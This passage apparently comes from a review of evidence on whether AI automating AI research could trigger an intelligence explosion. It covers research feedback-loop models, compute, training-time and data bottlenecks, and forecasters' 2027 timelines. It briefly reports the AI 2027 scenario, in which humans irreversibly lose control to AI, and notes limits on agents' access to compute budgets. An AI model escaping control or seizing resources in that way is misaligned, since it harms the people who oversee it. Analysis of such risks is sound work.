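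Another assumption is that more AI labour remains useful as it gets cheaper. In METR's work on the expenditure horizon, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. They found some improvements cheaply, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Each 1% speed-up by human contributors cost about $2,500, and their returns diminished much more slowly. If other research tasks are like this, running more copies of the same model would add little, and efficiency gains would matter less than Tadepalli's model suggests.

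### Why the calibrations differ

Cunningham and colleagues and Naam estimate how strong the loop is now, while Tadepalli estimates how strong it would eventually become as AI took over more of the research. The loop can strengthen over time, so a finding that it can't sustain an acceleration today is compatible with Tadepalli's result that it might eventually do so.

The calibrations also rely on different evidence. Self-reported uplift and spending shares reflect research as companies do it now, with its delays and supervision. Prices and time horizons mostly reflect model performance on tests, where progress has been faster than in everyday work, so Tadepalli's capability return is probably too optimistic for the next year or two.

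They also differ on r. Cunningham and colleagues' value of 1 is exactly on the dividing line, so in their calibration even full automation would lead only to steady exponential growth. Tadepalli's value of 1.07 is slightly above the line. Both numbers are so uncertain that we can learn almost nothing from this difference.

None of these calculations include the revenue from better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that a company could sustain an acceleration by spending its growing revenue on chips, even if the software loop were too weak to sustain it alone.

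### What companies could publish

AI companies have most of the data that would narrow these ranges. Tadepalli, Davidson, and Cunningham and colleagues all propose measurements that companies could publish.

| What a company could publish | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train each model since 2024, including reinforcement learning | How fast algorithms are improving |
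| Performance of new algorithms when trained with the previous year's compute | How much dependence on scale inflates r |
| Inference compute that its best models need for work of a fixed quality, year by year | The efficiency return |
| Spending on researchers, experiments and inference for research, year by year | The growth in research input, and AI's weight in research |
| Research tasks, the hours they take and how far AI has automated each one | The capability return |
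| Controlled trials of researchers using older and newer models | The gain in research effort per index point |

The growth rate of inference efficiency should be the first input to measure. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

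Some of this information already exists inside companies. Anthropic has sorted its model research and development into 378 types of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has published only the totals. Training new algorithms with last year's compute would take extra work but cost less than a full-size training run.

Companies could also ask their research managers how much faster a team would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. The answers would be subjective, but they would help show how much weight to give labour. The choice of weight changes the estimated strength of today's loop by a factor of three.

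Controlled trials would be more reliable. In METR's pilot, participants using Claude Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as those using Claude Opus 4.6. Even if labour were the only input to research, that speedup would meet the 15% threshold only if the models were within about four index points of each other. A useful trial would also have to include the slower and less certain parts of research.

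## What could hold the loop back: experiments, time, data and hard tasks

The fourth premise is that no other input blocks the loop. Even if automated researchers multiplied fast enough to offset diminishing returns, they would still need chips for experiments, time to train each new model, data to train it on, and people for any tasks too hard for AI. A shortage of experimental compute is probably the most serious of these limits, and the little evidence on it conflicts. Training time and data seem more likely to slow or narrow an acceleration than to prevent one. The effect of hard tasks depends on how fast AI takes them over.

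### Experiments

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if neither is much use alone. Research labour and experimental compute could be either. A larger workforce could save compute by studying old results more carefully and running only the most promising experiments. But if every idea has to be tested on thousands of chips, additional ideas have to wait until chips are free.

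Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs with a standard formula from economics. With equal weights, it is:

R = (½ L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ K^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here R is research output, L is labour, K is experimental compute and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. Let L and K both start at 1, and let automation multiply labour by 1,000 while compute stays fixed. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes 1/(½ × 1/1,000 + ½ × 1), so output only doubles. When σ is 2, it becomes (½ × √1,000 + ½ × √1)², and output rises about 266-fold.

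| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 2.9 times | 17 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | No limit |

Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on output, but the ceiling can be very high. At 0.9, a company's progress could accelerate enormously before the shortage of compute stopped the acceleration. Past experience is a poor guide to the elasticity. In the table, with ten times the labour, the results for different elasticities differ by a factor of less than three. They differ greatly only when labour has grown far more than compute, which no AI company has yet experienced.

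Whitfill and Wu also work out what each case means for a software-driven explosion. If the elasticity is above 1, compute doesn't change the condition from the previous section, that r has to exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, the threshold depends on labour's weight. With equal weights, r has to exceed 2, which is higher than any central estimate Tadepalli compares. If the elasticity is below 1, endless acceleration would require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

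They then estimated the elasticity from how AI companies responded to changing prices. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year, and come from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If pay doubles relative to the price of compute and a company responds by using more than twice as much compute per researcher, the elasticity is above 1.

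In their first specification, which measures raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, meaning that companies responded to each such doubling by using about six times as much compute per researcher. On this estimate, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so a fixed stock of chips need not prevent an intelligence explosion.

The second specification counts experiments rather than computing operations. It assumes that companies need to test ideas on models close in size to their best ones, so each experiment takes more compute as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided each company's research compute by its training compute to get the number of large experiments it could run. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers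 achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The answer reverses because compute got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. If the price of an operation falls tenfold while the largest training runs grow 1,000-fold, an experiment at a fixed fraction of that size costs 100 times as much. If researchers' pay also doubles, experiments become 50 times as expensive relative to researchers. A company that could easily replace experiments with people would have shifted its spending towards people. The four companies instead spent a growing share on compute, which suggests they couldn't easily do so.

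Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute for most companies and years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second specification, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong if it did. Epoch AI estimates that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments, which implies a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but a discrepancy this large shows how little outsiders know about it.

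The first result also depends heavily on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but 0.89 is on the other side of the dividing line in their model. The 0.9 row of the table roughly matches this case, where a limit exists but a company could be a long way from reaching it.

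### Learning from small experiments

The main reply to the compute objection is that researchers don't always have to test ideas at full size. If an experiment at a thousandth of the size gives the right answer, a company can run 1,000 of them with the compute for one full-size experiment. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-time gain like this doesn't affect whether an explosion is possible. To change that, researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from ever smaller experiments, and automated researchers would have to find out how.

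Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments. Scaling laws, for example, are formulas for predicting how a model's loss will fall as a company adds compute and data. But predicting how a familiar design will perform at a larger size is easier than finding out whether a new design will still be an improvement at that size. If a design helps little in small training runs but a lot in large ones, as in Davidson's mixture-of-experts example, a company that tested it only in small runs might reject it.

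Chan and colleagues suggest that automated researchers could also reduce their need for compute by making experiments more efficient, favouring research that uses less compute, or finding some improvements by reasoning alone. But making all software more efficient may not be enough. If training runs and experiments both become twice as efficient, and a company uses the savings to train a more advanced model, the number of experiments it can run at that model's scale hasn't changed.

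Training compute also limits progress when algorithms work best at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is C = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further adds nothing until the company gets more chips. Real algorithms probably depend less on scale than this, but to the extent that they do depend on it, automated researchers could produce improvements faster than a company could use them without more chips.

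The recent speed-up at Anthropic is some evidence against an elasticity near zero. If METR is right that AI caused most of it, additional research labour was useful even though compute hadn't grown as fast. Tadepalli's suspicion that Anthropic also increased its experimental compute weakens this evidence. A company could get much better evidence by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive, but suggest reducing the cost by using AI labour instead of human labour. Using AI labour would also let a company test much larger increases in labour than it could get by hiring.

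### Time

Automated researchers may write code in minutes, but training a leading model can take three months or more, and the new model can't help design its successor until it is ready. Ord's August 2026 essay for Forethought examines how this delay would affect the dynamics of an intelligence explosion.

Most mathematical models of the loop treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next one. In a simple case, the rate of improvement is the square of current capability, dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time measured in generations. The solution is A = 1/(1 − t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1. If a generation takes three months, capability in this model reaches infinity in three months.

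Now suppose a model can contribute only once it is finished. The equation becomes A(n+1) = A(n) + A(n)², where n is the number of completed generations.

| Months elapsed | Capability | Multiple of the previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 42 | 7 |
| 12 | 1,806 | 43 |
| 15 | 3,263,442 | 1,807 |

Exponential growth would multiply capability by the same number every three months. Here the multiple itself keeps rising, so capability eventually overtakes any exponential. But capability never reaches infinity, and wouldn't even with a much steeper equation, because only finitely many three-month generations fit before any date.

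A vertical asymptote therefore requires the generations to get shorter and shorter. Ord describes an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI running on those computers takes over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the AI works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, by which time computers would be infinitely fast.

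If no doubling could take less than three months, growth in computer speed would instead eventually become exponential. The first four doublings would take three years and nine months, and the fifth would finish at the four-year mark, when computers would be 32 times as fast as at the start. After that, their speed would rise 16-fold a year.

The generation time also has to fall quickly enough. If the first trip around the loop takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, 10,000 trips take almost ten years, and the total time grows without limit with more trips. If each trip instead takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into two years, and capability would reach infinity even if each trip added the same small amount. Shortening the loop matters more here than increasing the gain from each trip.

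Ord considers it very unlikely that companies could reduce the generation time to almost nothing, because every kind of improvement takes some minimum time. An agent might rewrite its supporting software in seconds, but the gains from this are limited while the underlying model stays the same. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the light-based process that prints today's most advanced chips could take decades. The fastest loops affect only a small part of AI development, so they would probably run out of improvements early.

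### Shortening a training run

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could repeatedly improve the same model through further training and better tools, instead of training a new one from scratch each time. This would let automated researchers benefit from some improvements within days or weeks. But they say it is unclear how far this can go, and a model's original pretraining may limit what later training can achieve.

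More efficient training could also shorten each run. If a company doubles its training efficiency, it can produce a model of the same quality in six weeks instead of three months. But it then has to choose between getting this model sooner and using the full three months to train a better one. In at least one well-known case, AI working directly on training efficiency has so far produced only modest gains. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, had found improvements that cut the training time of its language models by 1%.

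A company could also start a new training run every month without waiting for the last one to finish. It would get new models more often, but each run would still take three months, and the runs would have to share computing power unless the company added chips.

Even a three-month minimum for training runs would not rule out an intelligence explosion in the calendar sense. Four generations could fit ten years of progress at today's pace into one year if each delivered two and a half years of progress, though that is a large step. Ord emphasizes that a tenfold speed-up could be dangerously fast even without further acceleration.

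Ord thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Progress would first accelerate as AI replaced slow human work and shortened each generation. It would then become exponential, at a fast rate, once generations stopped getting shorter, and finally level off as the remaining improvements ran out. The acceleration could therefore be very large but still end long before AI reached any fundamental limit of intelligence.

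This makes it hard to recognise an unlimited explosion from a few months of data. If capability grew 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, growth would be faster than exponential. But even if monthly growth kept rising by ten percentage points each month, capability would never reach infinity. Ord proposes that AI companies report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning, because falling generation times would provide evidence that capability scores alone do not.

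### Data

Developers trained earlier language models mostly on text from the internet. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of this text is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Experts can write more training examples, but this becomes harder once a model is better than they are.

Mathematics and programming offer a way around the shortage because answers are easy to check. A model can write huge numbers of problems and solutions, and the developer can keep the ones that pass. Developers also build practice environments where, as in a video game, the model tries different actions and software scores the results. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself.

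Progress can be much slower when feedback has to come from the real world. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, cites a comparison of self-driving cars with AlphaZero by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that both improved as each version learned from experience, but that self-driving cars took decades because safety and practical concerns limited how quickly each version could learn.

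This difference could produce the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Better algorithms may raise both narrow capabilities and broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy, but only the narrow ones help improve algorithms further. If a company lacks good data on nursing or negotiation, its models may stay mediocre at these tasks while the loop continues at full speed.

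Suppose, for example, that each doubling of software efficiency makes models 50% better at improving algorithms. The first doubling also makes them 50% better at other work, but the second adds only 20% and the third only 5%, because the models have already learned most of what they can from the available data. Automated research would keep speeding up, while customers outside AI and similar fields would notice less and less improvement.

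There are already signs of such a split. Models have settled long-standing mathematical problems but did poorly when METR asked them to design AI evaluations. On the theoretical side, Ord says that even with unlimited efficiency, current methods might not produce a system that outperforms people in fields where nobody has a clear way to grade its work.

### Would better learning methods remove the data limit?

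Tom Davidson of Forethought told Transformer he is optimistic that AI researchers could overcome the shortage by finding methods that learn more from less data. People show that this is possible, since a teenager needs roughly 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, while Waymo needed vastly more data to train its cars. Davidson expects that a system able to learn many digital tasks efficiently would probably have a general learning method, and would then need only a little real-world data to learn physical tasks.

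On this view, a narrow acceleration could quickly become broad, which Cunningham and colleagues also consider possible. An AI system that was good only at optimising algorithms might discover a way for models to learn efficiently from little data while in use. The shortage of data in other fields would then matter much less.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy organisation GovAI, is more sceptical. Some of the knowledge needed for AI development exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done, so even a more efficient learner would lack the data to learn it. Reed imagines collecting some of this knowledge by having every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wear a camera and describe their work aloud. AI developers would first need months of recordings, the initial attempt to use them would probably fail, and many such delays could add several years to an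 AI takeoff.

Reed's chipmaking example is a better argument against a rapid hardware loop than against a software-driven explosion, which doesn't need new chips. AI companies already have detailed records of their own code, experiments and results, and their automated researchers can create more. But these records may not include a good researcher's reasons for abandoning one idea and pursuing another. Reed doubts that even very good automated researchers would be as capable of inventing entirely new approaches to AI, and Davidson's more efficient learning may require such approaches.

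A more immediate constraint is a limited supply of experts, according to Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI developers. To train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, the company needs people who are good at attacking AI systems, and these are hard to find. Expanding too quickly produces low-quality environments. AI could eventually do more of this work, but until then, growth in training data depends partly on scarce human labour.

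Transformer reports that companies trying to solve the problem now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and that some guesses put data generation at about 20% of their compute. Generating more data may therefore leave less compute for experiments that test algorithms.

Some past improvements in data may also be hard to repeat. Cunningham and colleagues discuss an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress has really been progress in data. Better filtering of pretraining text gives a large benefit at first and less after that, because less bad text remains to be removed. Practice environments seem to have more room for growth, and AI could help design them. The data limit is therefore weakest in fields where results can be checked, which is where the software loop is already strongest, so it would probably limit an explosion to fewer fields before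 it stopped one.

### Tasks that AI can't yet do

Amdahl's law applies to training as well as to research projects. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would make training about 1.8 times as efficient overall. Even making it infinitely efficient would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts", and expect AI to cause them because it will be better at improving some parts of training than others.

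A larger speed-up requires AI to take over the remaining tasks. The table shows the limit Amdahl's law sets on research speed as humans do a smaller share of the work.

| How automation proceeds | Human share of the work at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Maximum speed-up over the 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stalls after two years | 20% | 10% | 5% | 5% | From 5-fold to 20-fold |
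| The human share halves every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | From 5-fold to 40-fold |
| The human share falls by half, then three-quarters, then seven-eighths | 20% | 10% | 2.5% | 0.3% | From 5-fold to 320-fold |

In the second row, the maximum doubles every year, which allows steady exponential growth in research speed. In the third, it doubles, then quadruples, then rises eightfold. Some hard tasks always remain, but AI takes them over so quickly that they don't hold back the acceleration.

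Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a detailed economic model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). They find that bottlenecks don't rule out explosive (faster than exponential) growth if automation of new tasks advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they will constrain progress.

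Recent trends only partly support such rapid automation. Claude quickly came to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work, but people still led the rest in August. Maximum speed increases most when AI takes over the last few per cent of the work. Those tasks may include choosing research questions, where models have improved least, so fast progress on the first quarter is weak evidence of fast progress on the last few per cent.

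### Feedback from hardware and the economy

In a software-driven explosion, the number of chips stays fixed, but AI could also help design better chips and earn money to buy more. Davidson and colleagues combine these effects in what they call an innovation network, in which research in one field makes research in other fields more productive. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

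Two loops that are too weak to accelerate on their own can accelerate together. Suppose a 10% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 8% and hardware progress by 3%, while a 10% improvement in hardware speeds up hardware progress by 8% and software progress by 3%. If only software improves by 10%, its progress speeds up by 8%, so its percentage growth rate falls. If both improve by 10%, progress in each speeds up by about 11%, so both growth rates rise.

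The combined threshold can be low. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article about their research for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and that automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. This is because an economy can't quickly produce more people, but it can use its profits to build more machines that do the automated work, and those machines then produce more profits.

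Hardware research has an especially large effect because its returns have historically diminished much less than those of other fields. In the model, automating a hardware research task contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in producing ordinary goods and services. An estimate of the loop that considers only software could therefore miss an important source of acceleration.

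But the 13% threshold assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. As in the table on experiments, this means there is no ceiling, because enough output from automated tasks can always compensate for slow progress on the others. With a lower elasticity, each additional AI worker would help less, and growth would slow unless AI kept taking over new tasks. Davidson and colleagues believe such bottlenecks are important, so 13% is not a realistic estimate of when growth would explode.

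In one of their simulations, software research is fully automated along with 5% of tasks in every other sector, and economic output reaches infinity within six years. This simulation also leaves out the bottlenecks and treats progress as continuous, so it is open to Ord's objection that output couldn't reach infinity while chip factories took years to build. The six years are better understood as the time until the model stops being realistic. When the loops are only slightly stronger than the threshold, dramatic growth can take many decades in the same model.

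Hardware and economic feedback therefore make an eventual acceleration more likely, but they give less reason to expect one within months. Political opposition could slow these loops further. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that over three years developers had abandoned projects worth $85 billion.

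## How commentators weigh the evidence

The fifth premise is that all this happens within a few years. Nobody can measure that yet, so people's views on it depend on how they judge the evidence for the other four. Several well-known forecasters moved their predicted dates much earlier in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The moderates mostly accept that AI already speeds up AI research, but they doubt that this will grow into an intelligence explosion, or they expect it to take longer.

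### Two scenarios and their record

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that huge numbers of copies might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He relied mainly on trends in training compute and algorithmic efficiency, but also expected gains from letting models use tools and think for much longer. The essay was right about longer thinking: three months later, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Nobody can judge the essay's main forecast until the end of 2027.

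In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of a fast takeoff. Häggström (2026) writes in *Crunch time is now more than ever* that in the story's main version, humans irreversibly lose control in late 2027 and die out in 2030.

Whether the world is ahead of this scenario depends on the measure. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who wrote the scenario, calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026) that METR's assessment implies a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, five months earlier than in the scenario. But in September, Naam had concluded that everyday work at AI companies looked nothing like the scenario, because agents there could reliably handle only much shorter tasks. Both could be right, since a company's research can speed up a lot even if its agents fail at many of the tasks people give them.

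Kokotajlo and his co-authors have moved their dates back and forth. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. By November, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027. In their forecasting model, even with Kokotajlo's settings, a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's report had less than a 4% chance. The original story has therefore held up better on this point than the model they built later.

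### A model that trains its successor

In *Automating AI Research*, an essay dated May 4, Jack Clark (2026) estimates a 30% chance that a leading model will be able to train its own successor without human help by the end of 2027, and a better than 60% chance by the end of 2028. Axios reported the second figure. Clark expects someone to demonstrate this sooner with a smaller model, because leading models cost far more and need the work of many people.

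Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic but based the forecast mainly on public evidence about the first premise. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers from their code. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Anthropic also asks its models to speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic expects a person to take four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

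Models did less well on PostTrainBench, where they fine-tune small open models to raise those models' benchmark scores. The small models scored 25% to 28% when the best agents trained them and 51% when human researchers did. The agents' result was still substantial, because the human-trained versions came from skilled teams at leading companies.

Clark expected 2028 rather than 2027 mainly because of doubts about AI's creativity. AI research mostly consists of scaling up a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Clark thought AI could largely automate this work without radical new ideas. But Clark also thought the field needed some unconventional insights, and models had not yet produced any of great importance. In one project, mathematicians used a Google model to attempt about 700 open problems, got 13 solutions and considered one of them mildly interesting.

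By November, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. This weakens Clark's reason for expecting a delay, although solving a famous problem is different from choosing which problem to study. Clark's forecast fails if no model can train its successor by the end of 2028, in which case Clark would conclude that current methods have a fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix.

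### Cotra's one-year extrapolation

Cotra's essay of November 6, 2026 goes further, from automated research to superintelligence. The calculation, which Häggström quotes, has four steps:

1. About a year's worth of AI progress took Anthropic from a modest speed-up to roughly double the old pace.
2. At double the pace, another year's worth takes six months, so the pace should double again within six months.
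3. The next doubling then takes three months, and the one after that takes six weeks.
4. These intervals add up to one year, by which time capability would in theory be infinite.

Cotra calls this a naive extrapolation and doesn't expect literal infinity. Software efficiency would eventually reach a ceiling, but Cotra expects it to be very far above today's level.

The calculation assumes that METR's estimate is accurate, that the acceleration is smooth, and that every doubling of the pace takes the same amount of AI progress. The table shows what happens if each doubling takes more progress than the last, with the first still taking six months.

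| Progress needed for each doubling of the pace | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same each time (Cotra) | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks | 3 weeks | All doublings fit into one year |
| 1.5 times as much as the last | 6 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 months | 2.5 months | All doublings fit into two years |
| Twice as much as the last | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | The pace doubles every six months |
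| Three times as much as the last | 6 months | 9 months | 13.5 months | 20 months | Each doubling takes longer |

Even in the last row, the pace reaches eight times its old level after 15 months. The later steps therefore matter less than the second step, which assumes another doubling will happen. If the recent acceleration came largely from a single jump, such as Anthropic's move to a much larger model, the calculation fails at that step.

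Training time is a problem only for the later doublings, since six weeks is half the time it takes to train a leading model. If no doubling could take less than three months, the pace would still be 16 times its old level after a year. This limit would keep the pace from becoming infinite but would still allow an intelligence explosion in the calendar sense.

The extrapolation also provides an early test. If Cotra's second step is right, the yearly gain on the AECI should double to about 58 points by around the end of April 2027, although confirming the doubling would take a few more months of scores.

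### Forecasts for 2027

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. They roughly define that point as when a company would rather have only AIs doing its research than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
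| Extend the trend in Anthropic's published automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing uplift from each capability-index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Run the full model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

These results agree fairly well, but the methods aren't independent, because they draw on many of the same recent figures. The forecasters name METR's report as the biggest influence on their views. If Tadepalli is right that additional experimental compute caused over a third of Anthropic's acceleration, several of these dates would move later together.

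The February date has another weakness. In the typical simulation that matched METR's estimate, AI already had the research judgement of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with models' poor results on *TASTE*, the test of research proposals. *TASTE* is small, but the simulations may account for the speed-up with a skill that models don't yet have. The predicted date also moved later when Lifland and colleagues required the simulations to match a smaller, 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

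Others who accept that an explosion is possible in 2027 are less confident. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, gave superintelligence about a one in three chance within a year and considered it more likely than not within three years, in a statement that Häggström quotes. He relied on METR's report and on models of the feedback loop.

Mowshowitz wrote on November 9 that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but allowed that the estimates could be wrong, progress could hit bottlenecks, or the effects could be smaller than expected. Nine days later, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. Mowshowitz thought plans should work whether or not it arrived in 2027, because small differences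 in acceleration can move the date a lot.

### Self-improvement of unknown reach

The moderates usually accept the first two premises. The LessWrong post *An AI skeptic's case for recursive self-improvement*, written when Claude Opus 4.6 was a recent model, accepts that AI can write useful research code and will almost certainly speed up AI progress. It even says that recursive self-improvement seems inevitable in the short term, though how far and how fast it will go remain unknown.

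Citing Ord, the author attributes most of the gains of around late 2024 to inference scaling, and gives this as one reason for doubt. If progress requires more computing for every answer, a limited supply of chips should limit progress too, which the author finds partly reassuring.

A commenter replied that inference scaling can be real without having caused most of the improvement. Coding agents also learn from feedback, such as whether their programs pass tests, and developers have made inference much cheaper. Longer reasoning mattered most in the jump to the first reasoning models, so the author's reassurance applies mainly to that earlier period.

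The author also doubts that language models can lead to AI that matches people at everything, but explains why this might not stop recursive self-improvement. Suppose language models are a dead end and the right approach combines neural networks with explicit logical rules, as the AI researcher Gary Marcus has long argued. Language models could still help researchers develop that approach sooner by writing code and running experiments.

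This argument is sound, but models may give researchers only modest help. Models are most useful when researchers know what to measure, and a new approach may do badly on existing measures at first. The author doesn't expect an intelligence explosion in the next few years and declines to predict what will happen over ten, twenty or fifty. The author is uncertain partly because models' abilities are uneven, and might stay that way however much models improve, and partly because intelligence may have an upper limit not far above the best human minds.

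The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects the self-improvement loop to run but weaken considerably. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an Interconnects essay in circulation by March 2026, he predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. One difficulty is that agents are good at improving a single metric, while leading researchers have to make many changes work together. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities.

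Lambert also sees supervision as a limit. He thinks a researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, that only some people gain more from 30 or 40, and that few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using about three eight-hour days of agent time per day of human labour, so the average researcher had not yet reached the range where Lambert expects problems, though some were moving towards it. Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the heaviest tenth of users went from about $1,000 of agent use a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August.

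Lambert also expects managers to keep control of large computing budgets. A company may let agents run small experiments freely but is unlikely to give them billions of dollars' worth of chips. Companies could remove this limit, and a competitor's success might persuade them to. Lambert correctly predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step. The later doubling at Anthropic is harder to fit with a roughly linear trend, unless it turns out to be a one-time change of pace.

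Naam (September 2026) makes the most quantitative case among the moderates, calculating that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. The main doubt is about the third premise, and Naam thinks this doubt applies even to fully autonomous self-improvement.

The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay and wrote its introduction, is agnostic. Smith thinks Naam's case rests on many assumptions and that people will have to wait and see. Smith also questions how much the debate matters in practice. AI is already superhuman in many respects, and Smith expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike whether or not there is an explosion in 2027.

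Smith's point is a good reason not to treat the moderate position as a forecast of little change, but it is less persuasive about preparation. A government that has until 2040 can watch several generations of AI and change the rules that fail. If the same progress takes a year, the government may have to rely on the rules it already has.

### Mathematics as a preview of AI research

Patel, whose podcast has featured many AI researchers, moved from the moderate side to something close to the fast-takeoff view. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On November 13, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match or exceed the best experts in every field by 2030.

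Patel cites METR's report and the companies' figures, but the argument relies heavily on AI's progress in mathematics. Models went from barely solving school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in autumn 2026. They did this through great persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields, and Patel thinks AI research rewards the same strengths.

Ord is more cautious about what the mathematical results imply. In an essay that Patel quotes, Ord writes that there is "very little evidence" that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel answers that the systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities. Mathematicians value new concepts and understanding, but an AI company mainly wants methods that work. As an example, Patel cites a discussion with the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks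 people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier. Many researchers already knew its central technique, so a system good at combining known ideas might have found the transformer.

Patel is right that AI research needs less theory than mathematics does, but the comparison leaves out that checking a new model design takes far more resources than checking a proof. An AI that produces a thousand plausible designs has therefore made less progress than one that produces a thousand proofs. The comparison is strongest for improvements that small experiments can test reliably.

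Ord accepts the self-improvement loop but doubts its most extreme forms. His arguments about training time and inference costs are mostly about how an acceleration would unfold, and less about when it would happen. Although he disagrees with Cotra, he isn't relaxed about the next few years, because he thinks even a limited speed-up could be dangerous.

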